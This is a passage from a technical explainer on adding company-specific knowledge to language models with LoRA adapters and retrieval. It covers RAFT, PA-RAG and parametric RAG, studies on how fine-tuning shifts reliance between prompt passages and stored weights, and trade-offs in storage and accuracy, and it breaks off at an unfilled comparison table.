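Their recipe of many varied documents about each fact is essentially the one that works best for closed-book recall. The better the firm teaches the 30-day rule, the harder it will probably be to override. But a retrieved page is stronger evidence than a user's bare claim that sources disagree, so the firm's training may be easier to override than theirs was.

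How the page is written also matters. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements about well-known facts, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They tested the base and instruct versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

| Form of the false statement | Base models that followed it | Instruct models that followed it |
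|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 65–87% | 22–37% |
| A coherent passage with supporting detail | 98–100% | 88–99% |

The instruct models mostly ignored the short sentence and mostly accepted the passage. If the same holds for facts learned through an adapter, a model might ignore a page that reads only "Expense claims: 14 days" and give the old deadline, but accept a paragraph that gives the new deadline, its start date and the reason for it. The firm can write its pages that way at no cost. But the study tested facts learned in pretraining, not facts learned through an adapter.

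Pandere and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Some heads push the model to answer from the prompt, and others push it to answer from its weights. Between 60% and 82% of the most influential heads were the same in the base and instruct versions, so instruction training had mainly changed how much influence each head had. In the base models, switching off five heads that favour the prompt lowered the rate of following it by 31 to 83 percentage points. Because so few heads have such a large effect, a little further training could plausibly shift the balance between the prompt and the weights.

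Better prompts help only some of the time. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 56% when the passages contradicted what it had learned in training. In the same study, a prompt designed to keep models faithful to their passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score from 49.0% to 67.4% on single-step questions from ConFiQA, a benchmark built on passages with altered facts. The same prompt cut the score from 53.1% to 15.1% on FaithEval, where the conflict lies in the reasoning instead of a single fact.

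One encouraging result comes from *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 study that turned retrieved passages into small sets of weights and also left the passages in the prompt. The study found that this combination was the most accurate option on ConFiQA for every model tested, and that the extra weights made the models follow the passages more closely. The firm has the reverse problem, however, because in the study the weights and the prompt held the same text, and both contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. An adapter should help the model follow the current page as long as the two agree.

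The retriever can be out of date as well. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a benchmark from facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025. The title of world's richest person, for example, changed hands six times in that period. Ordinary retrieval struggled on this benchmark, as did several methods that update the weights. Dense retrievers are poor at telling dates apart, so the 30-day and 14-day pages look almost identical to them. Liu and colleagues therefore rank each item by

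score = a · similarity + (1 − a) · exp(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the gap between the item's date and the period the question asks about, τ sets how fast the second term fades, and a sets the balance between the two. With τ at one year, a page from last month gets 0.92 on the second term and a three-year-old page gets 0.05. For a policy manual this would bury old rules that are still in force. Deleting superseded pages from the index is simpler and safer.

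### How fine-tuning can teach a model to skip the passage

An adapter can also change how much a model relies on its prompt in general, including for facts absent from the adapter's training data. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found this effect in ordinary instruction training. They gave models passages that contradicted well-known facts and tracked how often the answer followed the passage. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from about 30% to 60% early in training and then fell back to about 35%, while standard benchmark scores kept improving. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data.

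One proposed explanation for why a model comes to rely less on the passage during fine-tuning is that it can answer some training examples from memory. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs the passage to answer which instrument she played, but it can answer the same question about Einstein without reading. Early in training, the examples that require the passage have higher loss, so they dominate the updates and the model learns to use the passage. Once it answers those well, the other examples dominate, and the model lowers its loss on them by relying on what it already knows.

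Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Let P(passage) and P(memory) be the probabilities the model gives to the two conflicting answers, and let

M = P(passage) / (P(passage) + P(memory))

Under their assumptions, M rises after the first training step and falls after the second.

Their experiments support this explanation. Removing every example that mentioned countries or capitals didn't stop the decline on questions about capitals, so memorised answers weren't the cause. Training only on examples that came with a passage didn't stop it either. But removing the quarter of the examples that the model could predict best without the passage almost eliminated the decline. Adding examples with altered facts helped only on similar questions, and in one run it cut accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension from 76% to 62%.

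If a firm has trained the manual into its adapter, the model can now answer every question about the manual from memory. Further training on those questions paired with their passages therefore risks teaching it to ignore the passages. The theory also implies that closed-book question-answer pairs, which are central to training for recall, push attention away from the prompt. The study did not include an adapter trained on private documents, so the size of the effect in the firm's case is unknown.

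DKL's good scores on retrieved passages don't show whether the model read the answer in the passage or recalled it from training, because the answer is the same when the passage and the adapter agree. To find out, the firm can take 100 rules, change the number in each retrieved page, and count how often the answer matches the changed page. It should run the same test on the model without the adapter, which may already ignore some of the changes.

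The firm should also run that test in the chat format its employees will use. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked models to find it. Across eight open models, most instruct versions did worse than their base versions, and much of the loss came from the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Llama 2 13B Chat recalled 92.1% of the hidden sentence's key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. With the markers, the models gave less attention to the user's text, where a retrieval system usually puts its passages.

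Wang and colleagues found that only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular training sets depended heavily on text the user had supplied. They added a special token to those instructions during training and to every prompt during testing. In one run, Llama 2 7B's score on a test of finding hidden sentences rose from 34% to 70%, but its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. On ordinary reading comprehension, the token added less than three points. The models tested are old and small, and the hidden-sentence test is now easy for many newer ones.

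### Right answers without a source

When the retriever misses an answer and the adapter supplies it from training, the response is unfaithful to the retrieved passages even if it is true. DKL's percentages for Mistral on the storage guide imply 271 correct answers, 107 of them to questions where the retriever had missed the answer. Unless the retrieved passages helped in some way that the retrieval check didn't detect, about four in ten of the correct answers had no supporting passage that a reader could look up.

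DKL's evaluation couldn't detect this because the judge model received the question, a reference answer and the answer it was grading, but not the passages. Its grades matched those of human graders on 97% of a small sample of answers given with retrieval, so it probably judged correctness well.

A lawyer, an auditor or a nurse who has to cite the source can't use an answer they can't trace, though this may not matter much if the firm's assistant only has to be right. The 28 wrong answers that DKL gave on the missed passages would also look just like the 107 right ones. Citations can make the problem worse if the model attaches a retrieved page to a number it recalled from its weights.

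If the retriever misses the new page that changes 30 days to 14, the stale adapter will fluently answer "30 days", and the only sign of the error will be that no retrieved page contains that number. An automatic check for unsupported claims would catch this, but it would also reject the adapter's correct answers that no retrieved page supports. A firm that enforces the check strictly therefore loses most of the benefit of training the adapter.

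As a compromise, a server can switch an adapter on or off for each request. The system could first run the instruct model alone, telling it to answer only from the retrieved passages and to decline if they don't contain the answer. Only after a refusal would it run the adapted model, and it would label that answer as recalled from training, with no source, and give the date of the training data. This requires a second run on some questions and depends on the first model declining when it should. When it doesn't, the employee gets an answer from the wrong page, as in any other retrieval system.

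## Training an adapter to answer from retrieved passages

Most of the adapters described so far were trained on plain documents and question-answer pairs. The firm can also train one on examples that look like the prompts its retrieval system produces, with a question and several passages. This trains the model to find an answer among irrelevant text, and lets the firm decide what the model should do when the passages don't contain one.

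An example built from the leave policy might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How many unused days can I take into next year? |
| Passage with the answer | The 2026 rule on carrying over up to five days |
| Distractor passages | The rules on sick leave, unpaid leave, part-time hours and booking leave in August |
| Target answer | The 2026 leave policy says "Employees may carry over up to five days of unused annual leave", so you can take up to five. |

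The loss normally covers only the target answer.

### RAFT and the missing passage

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, used this format to train Llama 2 7B. Each question came with one answering passage and four distractors. GPT-4 wrote target answers that reason towards a conclusion and quote the passage. For some of the questions, the researchers left the answering passage out:

```
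share P:       question + answering passage + distractors  →  answer
share 1 − P:   question + distractors only                 →  the same answer
```

The second kind of example teaches the model to answer even when it can't find the answer in the passages. The target is still the full answer, so the model can lower the loss only by memorising it. Zhang and colleagues say they are "compelling the model to memorize answers", and the recipe has no examples in which the model should decline.

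The target answers also contain quotations, so when the passage is missing, training teaches the model to quote text that isn't in the prompt. The firm could catch this by searching the prompt for every sentence the model puts in quotation marks.

The best value of P, the share of training examples that include the answering passage, was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. Every test prompt included the answering passage, so leaving it out of some training examples helped on two of the three datasets even when retrieval never failed. The experiment doesn't show how much this helps when retrieval fails. Training with distractors also helped, as models trained with only the answering passage did worse when they had to answer from three retrieved passages.

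RAFT's headline scores are harder to interpret. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, RAFT scored 35.3%, while a model trained on question-answer pairs without passages scored 4.4%. The untrained chat model scored 0.03% with the passages in its prompt. That score is too low to reflect its reading ability, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to an answering style that didn't match the reference answers. Much of RAFT's gain therefore probably comes from learning the expected format. On yes-or-no questions about medical research, where format matters less, RAFT scored 73.3% and the model trained without passages scored 71.6%. Training on answers that included reasoning and quotations beat training on bare answers on four of five datasets, by 4 to 15 points.

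### PA-RAG and the same question seen both ways

In RAFT, each question appears either always with the passage that answers it or always without it. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, show that this makes the model memorise some parts of the documents and only learn to look up others. They trained LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B on an IBM storage guide that a later IBM team also used for DKL. They trained one adapter without the answering passage for questions on chapters 1 to 3 and with it for questions on chapters 4 and 5, and another on a random mix.

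For questions on chapters 4 and 5 where the retriever missed the passage, the first adapter's answers contained 68.1% of the words in the reference answers, and the mixed adapter's contained 75.0%. For questions on chapters 1 to 3 where the retriever found the passage, the first adapter scored 76.0% and the mixed adapter 79.9%. The model had learned not to use passages about the early chapters.

The PA-RAG method has a larger model write several answers to each question, 4.6 on average, in different styles. The prompt for each answer randomly includes or omits the passage, so most questions appear both with and without it. Every question opens with a phrase naming the documents. To limit forgetting, the training set also includes general requests on topics such as code and mathematics, with the original model's replies as the targets.

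This table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model marked correct:

| Guide | Method | Passage missed | Passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Untrained | 61.1 | 93.4 |
| Storage | RAFT | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| Storage | PA-RAG | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| Mainframe | Untrained | 58.6 | 73.2 |
| Mainframe | RAFT | 73.1 | 78.0 |
| Mainframe | PA-RAG | 83.7 | 87.7 |

These scores overstate how well both methods work. The researchers generated over 5,000 question-answer pairs from the 76-page storage guide and set aside a random tenth for testing, so many test questions must closely resemble training questions. In DKL's later tests on the same guide, PA-RAG scored 74% when retrieval missed the passage. But RAFT benefited from the same overlap and still made Mistral worse at using a passage that was retrieved.

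Most of PA-RAG's benefit came from the extra answers. With one answer per question, its score fell from 91.0% to 79.0% when retrieval missed the right passage and from 98.1% to 88.8% when retrieval found it. Removing the phrase that names the documents changed the average on four general benchmarks by only 0.1 points and overall accuracy by less than one point. This is weak evidence against the earlier suggestion that naming the firm in every training sentence might protect old facts from interference. The general requests had a larger effect. PA-RAG lost 1.2 points on those benchmarks with them and 3.1 without them, while RAFT lost 5.4.

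### Relevant passages and the Information Abundance Paradox

Putting the answering passage in the training prompt may reduce how much of its content the model memorises. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) proposes the Information Abundance Paradox: if the training text already supplies the information needed for a prediction, training puts less pressure on the model to store that information in its weights.

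To test this, they trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using multiple-choice exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each training question came with eight single-sentence "documents". Zero, four or eight of them supported the right answer, and the rest came from another subject. At test time the model had eight supporting sentences, eight sentences written to steer it towards a wrong answer, or none. The table gives average accuracy across the four subjects as the number of supporting sentences in training goes from zero to eight.

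| Model | Supporting sentences | Misleading sentences | No sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 | 28.6 → 23.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 | 40.6 → 37.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 | 54.4 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 | 57.6 → 55.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 | 64.7 → 58.4 |

The benefit shrinks as models grow, while the damage from misleading text stays at about 15 to 18 points. Four relevant sentences gave nearly all the benefit of eight and, for most models, about half the loss in closed-book accuracy or less, which is a good reason to keep some unhelpful retrievals in the training set. But the loss on misleading sentences was almost as large with four as with eight.

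The behaviour in the middle column can also help the firm. A model that replaces its own answer with whatever the prompt contains will repeat a wrong page, but it will also follow the new 14-day expense deadline when the adapter was trained on the old 30-day one. The test sentences were extreme, because the model that wrote them had the right answer and was told to support or undermine it.

This result is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' finding in the last section that fine-tuning can teach a model to skip the passage, if the model learns whichever way of answering is easier. Goyal and colleagues traced the effect to examples the model could already answer from memory. Exam questions with eight leading sentences are much easier to answer by reading.

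Uzunoglu and colleagues also compared the average size of the gradient in the MLP layers with its size in the attention layers at each training step. In all 20 combinations of model and subject, the ratio of MLP to attention gradients was lower with eight relevant sentences than in training on the questions alone. This makes sense because a small change in the attention layers can let the model copy the answer from a supporting sentence. Once that works, little error remains to make the MLP layers store the fact.

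In a further test on models of up to 4 billion weights, they trained with eight relevant sentences but updated only the attention layers or only the MLP layers. Attention-only training scored 2 to 9 points higher than MLP-only training when the prompt included supporting sentences, 6 to 12 points lower when it included misleading ones, and 2 to 3 points lower when it included none. Adapting only the attention layers, suggested earlier as a way to teach house style, may therefore also make a model rely more on its prompt.

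There is a short mathematical argument behind the paradox. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the average error to stay at or below ρ when the model sees k tokens of context. For any longer context m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra text and behave like the one with the shorter context. The inequality shows that the weights can get away with storing less, but it doesn't show that training makes them do so. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, including some on pretraining. Small models with up to 750 million weights, trained on long books, did best on closed-book questions when the training text came in stretches of about 2,000 tokens, and they got worse with longer ones.

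### Training the model to decline

RAFT and PA-RAG both train the model to answer from memory when the passage containing the answer is missing. A firm that has to show its sources may prefer the model to respond that the passages don't contain the answer.

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) trained for this directly. Its prompts used Wikipedia facts whose references were dated after May 2024, too recent to be in the training data of the four older models that generated the answers. Half of the prompts contained the passage with the answer, and the other half contained only similar-looking distractors. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked every token in the models' answers that the passages did not support.

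The researchers attached a small network, the detection head, to the middle layer of the model being trained. At each token t, it estimates the probability pₜ that the token is made up. Training adjusts the head and a rank-32 LoRA adapter together, using the loss

L = L_answer + λ · L_detect

L_detect = −Σₜ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

where yₜ is 1 if Gemini marked the token and 0 if it didn't, and λ is 1. The gradient from L_detect passes through the adapter in the lower half of the model, which pushes the internal vectors for supported and unsupported tokens apart.

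| Llama 2 7B Chat | Untrained | LoRA on reference answers | LoRA with detection head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| With the answer in the passages | 43.0% | 60.9% | 15.5% |
| Without it | 70.9% | 26.8% | 11.1% |
| Questions declined (ideal 50%) | 23.0% | 66.6% | 45.2% |

The middle column shows that refusal training can make a model refuse too often. The model's refusal and accuracy figures imply that it declined about 58% of the questions that the passages answered, so most of its "hallucinations" there were probably false claims that the answer was missing. With the detection head, it wrongly declined only about 4% of these questions.

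Llama 2 was a very weak starting point. Qwen3 4B hallucinated on only 5.6% of the same questions before fine-tuning, and the method reduced that to 3.6%. A firm starting from a recent model should therefore first measure how often that model invents answers in the firm's own retrieval system. Ridder and colleagues did not check whether the training harmed the model's other skills.

The head can also flag suspect words while the model writes. With Qwen3 4B, it scored a made-up token higher than a supported one 93% of the time on the researchers' own test questions and 77% of the time on a benchmark from another group. An alert on unsupported numbers would help an employee even if the model's answers stayed the same.

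### False passages and contradicting passages

A retrieved passage can also contain a wrong answer. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) prepared 1,653 questions on legal documents, scientific papers and other text, each with one true passage and one plausible invented one. The target answer used only the true passage. After 20 training steps, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on 165 held-out questions, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 77.0% to 98.2%. Wrapping the passages in XML tags to separate them more clearly didn't help.

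The gain is impressive for so little training, but it isn't clear what the model learned. Every prompt contained exactly one invented passage, and the invented passages may have had a recognisable style. On a real shared drive, a false page is usually an outdated one, written by the same HR department in the same style as the current page. The firm could build more realistic examples by pairing the 2023 and 2026 editions, each with its date, and writing the target answer from the newer one. The model could then learn to use the dates, which will still be there when employees use the system.

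A different problem arises when the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. Researchers test this with counterfactual passages, in which they change a fact that the model knows. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* compares four training methods on such passages, including Context-DPO, which uses preference training to favour answers that follow the passage.

The study's own method, ProbeRAG, is more elaborate. GPT-4o splits the passages into single statements, and a filter keeps those most similar to the question. A small classifier then reads the model's internal vector for each statement and predicts whether it contradicts what the model believes. ProbeRAG puts tags around the contradicting statements and fine-tunes the model with the loss

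L = (1 − λ) · L_answer + λ · average of (1 − aᵢⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to an earlier token j inside a tagged statement. The second term rewards the model for attending to exactly the text it would otherwise be inclined to overrule.

On single-step questions with altered facts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the exact answer from the passage 49.0% of the time untrained, 76.7% with Context-DPO and 91.7% with ProbeRAG. On FaithEval, where the strict prompt had made results worse, none of the trained models fell below the untrained score of 53.1%, and ProbeRAG reached 64.4%. Training did little harm to ordinary reading comprehension, which Context-DPO left almost unchanged and ProbeRAG raised from 46.0% to 53.3%. Part of ProbeRAG's lead may come from filtering out irrelevant statements, which the other training methods don't do. Context-DPO did not improve Qwen3 8B's score, which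 was 64.2% before training and 63.9% after.

Counterfactual training and Finetune-RAG could work against each other, because counterfactual training teaches the model to follow the retrieved passage over what it has memorised, while Finetune-RAG teaches it that some passages are false. The conflict is smaller if the model can judge a passage by something in the prompt, such as the passage's date, without relying on what it has memorised.

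### What this training costs other skills

Training on retrieval prompts can cause a lot of forgetting. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAug*, trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a retrieval benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one. The CRAG score rose from −13.1% to 8.8%, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 71.9% to 48.8%. The score on OmniEval, another retrieval benchmark, also fell, from 66.1% to 51.6%, so the model hadn't become better at using passages in general. Forgetting was worse with longer passages.

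Their remedy, SelfAug, penalises changes in what the model predicts while it reads the prompt:

L = L_answer + α · KL( p_tuned(x) ‖ p_original(x) )

Here x is the question and passages, and the penalty compares the two models' next-token predictions at each position in x. (This α is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant.) Self-distillation, described earlier, protects old facts in much the same way. SelfAug applies the penalty to the input, which training would otherwise ignore, so the model's answers can still change. It requires an extra run through the original model but no extra data.

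With SelfAug, the CRAG score was slightly higher, at 10.9%, and instruction-following recovered to 62.1%, still almost 10 points below the original. A competing method that forces the adapter's changes away from the existing weights preserved slightly more instruction-following, at 63.8%, but scored only 2.4% on CRAG.

### Tuning the retriever as well

If the retriever often misses the right page, the firm might do better to train the retriever. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the options. They used two small dense retrievers and two generators, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which write the answers. The generators had rank-16 QLoRA adapters. Each system retrieved five passages from about 30 million Wikipedia passages. These are averages on PopQA, a set of questions about more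 and less well-known subjects:

| What they trained | Exact answers | Right passage in top five | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6% | 17.4% | 0 |
| Retriever | 18.2% | 30.8% | 0.4 |
| Generator | 32.1% | 17.4% | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 40.6% | 30.8% | 3.2 |
| Both, one after the other | 41.0% | 33.3% | 9.4 |
| Both, jointly | 41.6% | 33.1% | 8.0 |

Joint training rewards the retriever for finding passages that make the generator more likely to answer correctly. It doesn't need labels showing which passage answers each question, but here it took two and a half times as long as separate training to gain one point. The firm will have those labels because it generates each training question from a known passage, so separate training is the obvious choice.

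The large advantage of training the generator over training the retriever is misleading, because the scores require an exact match and a trained generator learns to give short answers in the expected form. The trained generators were right on 32.1% of questions although the retriever found the labelled passage for only 17.4%, so they must have answered many questions from memory or from unlabelled passages. Training the retriever first takes fewer resources. A retriever searching one manual should also miss far less often than one searching all of Wikipedia, which leaves less to gain from training either component.

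### What to put in the training mixture

The firm can build all the examples it needs from the questions and passages it has already generated.

| Passages in the prompt | Target answer | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|
| The current page and several distractors | Quotes the page, then answers | Finding the answer among irrelevant text |
| The 2023 and 2026 editions, with dates | Follows the 2026 edition | Choosing between pages by date |
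| The current page with a number changed | Follows the changed page | Trusting the page over the adapter's memory |
| Distractors only, for a rule in the manual | Answers from memory, or declines | Coping with a retrieval failure |
| Distractors only, for a question outside the manual | Says the passages don't answer it | Declining instead of guessing |

In the examples with a changed number, the number should be different each time, so that the adapter doesn't memorise any one wrong value. The same question should appear in several of the rows, with differently worded answers, because PA-RAG's results suggest that a model otherwise learns to answer from the passages for some topics and from memory for others.

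No study has tested all five kinds together, so the proportions are guesswork. PA-RAG did best with the answering passage missing from 40% of examples for one guide and 60% for the other, and Ridder and colleagues left it out of half. Leaving it out of about half of the firm's examples is a sensible start.

For the fourth row, the target should always be the answer from memory or always be a refusal. If the training data mixes the two, the model has no way to tell which to give, because the prompts look the same. A firm that needs sources should use refusals for every prompt without the answer and accept that the adapter will recall less. A firm that also wants recall can train two adapters, one on the passages with refusals and another on the documents themselves. The first would replace the plain instruct model in the two-run system described in the last section.

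## Storing documents in separate adapters instead of in the prompt

A firm can also give every document its own small adapter and have the retriever pick adapters instead of text. The prompt then contains only the question, and when a rule changes, the firm retrains only one adapter.

Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, call this design parametric RAG. Applied to the firm's paragraph on carrying over leave, it works like this:

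1. The model rewrites the paragraph once and writes three questions about it, with answers.
2. Each training example joins the rewritten paragraph, one question and its answer into a single text. A rank-2 adapter on the MLP matrices trains on these examples for one pass, with the loss covering every token.
3. When an employee asks about unused leave, a retriever that matches words finds the three most relevant paragraphs.
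4. The server adds those paragraphs' adapters to each adapted matrix: W′ = W + α(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃).
5. The changed model answers from the question alone.

Su and colleagues report that each document's adapter takes 4.72 MB for Llama 3 8B. They count two matrices in each MLP layer, but Llama has three, and adapting all of them would take about 7 MB. If the firm split its manual into 500 passages of 100 words, the adapters would take up 2.4 to 3.5 GB, compared with about 300 KB for the text itself.

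They estimate that preparing a document takes about as much computation as processing 12 times its length in tokens, and that with six retrieved passages per question, this reduces total computation once a service receives more than two questions per document. With three passages, as in their experiments, the threshold is four questions per document.

Llama 3 8B answered 1.14 to 1.18 times as fast with adapters as with passages in the prompt, counting the 0.32 seconds taken to merge and load the adapters. The headline figure of 1.29 to 1.36 times leaves out that time.

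The accuracy results look strong. These are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, for Llama 3 8B:

| Question set | Passages in prompt | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |

The comparison overstates the adapters' advantage because the retrieval baseline is poor. In *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, a separate group, Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), also tested the model with no documents. It scored 42.4 on ComplexWebQuestions, seven points more than with passages in its prompt. The passages clearly helped only on PopQA, where they raised the score from 8.0 to 16.1.

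Some of the adapters' gain probably comes from learning to give short answers in the expected form. When Su and colleagues started each document's adapter from one already trained on 600 question-answer pairs from the benchmarks' training sets, the ComplexWebQuestions score rose from 45.4 to 55.9.

### Picking the right adapter

Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone book into eight parts and trained a rank-4 adapter on each. They compared these with a single rank-32 adapter, with the same total number of weights, trained on the whole book. When a router always chose the right small adapter, the eight stayed accurate, while the single adapter did badly. The phone numbers would fill only a tiny fraction of a rank-32 adapter, so splitting the book probably helped by making training easier, not by adding capacity.

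Real routers sometimes choose the wrong adapter. In a second test, each of 15 research papers had its own adapter, and an embedding model matched questions to papers. This setup scored well below perfect routing and below a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. The single adapter holds a little about every paper, so it avoids the routing mistakes that leave the model with nothing about the right one.

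Routers that choose adapters using the question's tokens didn't solve the problem. On QuALITY, three such methods scored 33.7% to 36.3%, against 37.8% for embedding similarity. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, two of the three beat embedding similarity, one of them only slightly.

### Merging several adapters

Retrieving three adapters and merging them makes it more likely that the right one is included, but the results depend heavily on how they are merged. Adding them together, as parametric RAG does, gave by far the worst results in Back and colleagues' tests, because the combined change to the weights is three times the average of the individual changes. Dividing the sum by three recovered most of the lost performance. Plain addition may have worked for Su and colleagues because their adapters train on only a few examples, in a single pass, and so change the weights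 less.

The best rule was TIES, an earlier method for merging models. It discards each adapter's smallest changes. For each remaining weight, it picks the sign with the larger total change and averages only the values with that sign. With three retrieved adapters, this performed almost as well as the single adapter trained on everything.

Merging adapters lowers scores even when the router makes no mistakes. Back and colleagues merged only the adapters for documents that the test questions came from, and scores fell steadily as the number of adapters rose from one to five. A model can give little attention to an irrelevant passage in its prompt, but it can't ignore an adapter that has been merged into its weights.

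Splitting a document also separates facts that belong together. Back and colleagues trained one adapter per section of each NarrativeQA story. Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.4 with the best three adapters merged, and 27.1 with a single adapter for the whole story. The firm would have the same problem with its warehouse supervisors, because their grade and leave allowance would be in different adapters.

### Separating facts from answering habits

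An adapter trained on questions about one document learns the document's facts, but it also learns how to answer questions. Merging ten such adapters applies the lesson about answering ten times. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, therefore train one task adapter first, on general examples of the task, and freeze it. They then train each document's adapter on top of it with the loss

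L = L_answer + λ · Σ ‖A_task A_docᵀ‖²

where the sum runs over the adapted layers. The rows of an A matrix are the input patterns that the adapter detects, so the penalty is zero when the two adapters detect entirely unrelated patterns. A stricter version builds the document adapter so that overlap is impossible. When a question arrives, the server loads the task adapter once and adds an average of the retrieved document adapters.

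The researchers tested three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights, merging up to ten adapters. Ordinary parametric RAG often got worse as more adapters were merged, while the separated versions were usually steadier. Part of this improvement may also come from averaging the adapters, since the original parametric RAG adds them together. Plain retrieval remained competitive in some cases, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

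Su, Mo and colleagues reduce the number of adapters instead. Their method, Poly-PRAG, trains a small shared set, usually 20, along with a list of mixing weights for each document. The document's adapter is then

A = Σ wᵢAᵢ and B = Σ wᵢBᵢ

with the weights w adding up to 1. For Llama 3 8B, the average score across the question sets was 42.7, against 41.6 for one adapter per document. Storage fell from 24 GB to 218 MB in a test with eight shared adapters. The 24 GB figure is hard to reconcile with the 300 documents they mention, since it implies 80 MB per document. Preparing a document for a smaller model took 4.8 seconds instead of 15.2.

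A new document needs only new mixing weights. On comparison questions from HotpotQA, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.4 with this method and 42.5 with full training. But the same model scored 39.5 with no documents, so the test is weak evidence about whether a few mixing weights can hold a new document's facts. The mixing weights also grouped documents by type of question, such as what occupation two people share, which suggests that the shared adapters partly learned how to answer each type.

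### Networks that write the adapter

Another way to avoid training an adapter for every document is to train a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a document and outputs an adapter's weights.

DyPRAG, a 2025 system, trains ordinary document adapters, trains a hypernetwork to reproduce them, and then deletes the originals. The hypernetwork receives only the model's internal vector for the document's last token. In Su, Mo and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, DyPRAG scored 13.6 on PopQA, while the separately trained adapters scored 26.1. DyPRAG probably scored lower because one vector can't hold enough of a document's facts.

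Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025), in *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, designed a hypernetwork whose adapters can be added together. The goal is for a model with the sum of two passages' adapters to behave like the original model with both passages in its prompt. They prove that the difference between the two models' outputs is at most

Lη + ε

Here η is the distance between the sum of the two adapters and the single adapter that the network would generate for both passages together. L is how strongly the output reacts to a change in the adapter, and ε is the remaining error of that single adapter. In the proof, replacing the sum with the single adapter changes the output by at most Lη, and replacing the single adapter with the actual text changes it by ε. Training penalises both η and ε. Since addition ignores order, the sum doesn't record which passage came first, so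 the firm's 2023 and 2026 adapters would each have to include their own date.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIK, a network with about a billion weights that writes adapters for Qwen3 4B. It reads the model's internal vectors for every token at every layer, instead of compressing the document into one vector, and writes a rank-16 adapter for all the MLP layers in one pass. CLIK learns by matching the answers Qwen3 4B gives when the document is in its prompt. Training took 39,100 GPU-hours and the network works only for that model, but once trained it can turn a 2,048-token document into an adapter in 0.43 seconds.

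To check that answers came from the document, Zhong and colleagues wrote counterfactual probes. Some passages described invented people and places, some came in pairs that differed in one made-up fact, and some contradicted a well-known fact, such as the location of a landmark. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE are two other hypernetworks.

| Percentage of answers | Text in prompt | CLIK | SHINE | Doc-to-LoRA |
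|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about an invented subject | 91.4 | 67.4 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Right for both passages in a pair | 88.6 | 56.3 | 34.9 | 22.8 |
| Followed the passage against a known fact | 84.7 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 37.9 |
| Kept the known fact | 11.9 | 32.4 | 43.0 | 55.4 |

CLIK transfers facts, since the unadapted model got only 1.3% of the invented subjects right. But it misses about a third of them, compared with about a tenth for the model with the text in its prompt. It also answers from its original training nearly three times as often. That could be a serious problem for a firm whose rules differ from the usual ones.

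### Adapters against a cached prompt

Parametric RAG's main selling point is that the model doesn't have to reread the documents for every question, but servers can already avoid that with ordinary text. When a model reads a document, its attention layers compute a key and a value vector for every token. The server can store these vectors in a KV cache and reuse them for the next question.

Zhong and colleagues compared the options for 2,048-token documents:

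| What the server keeps | Size | Delay for another question | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
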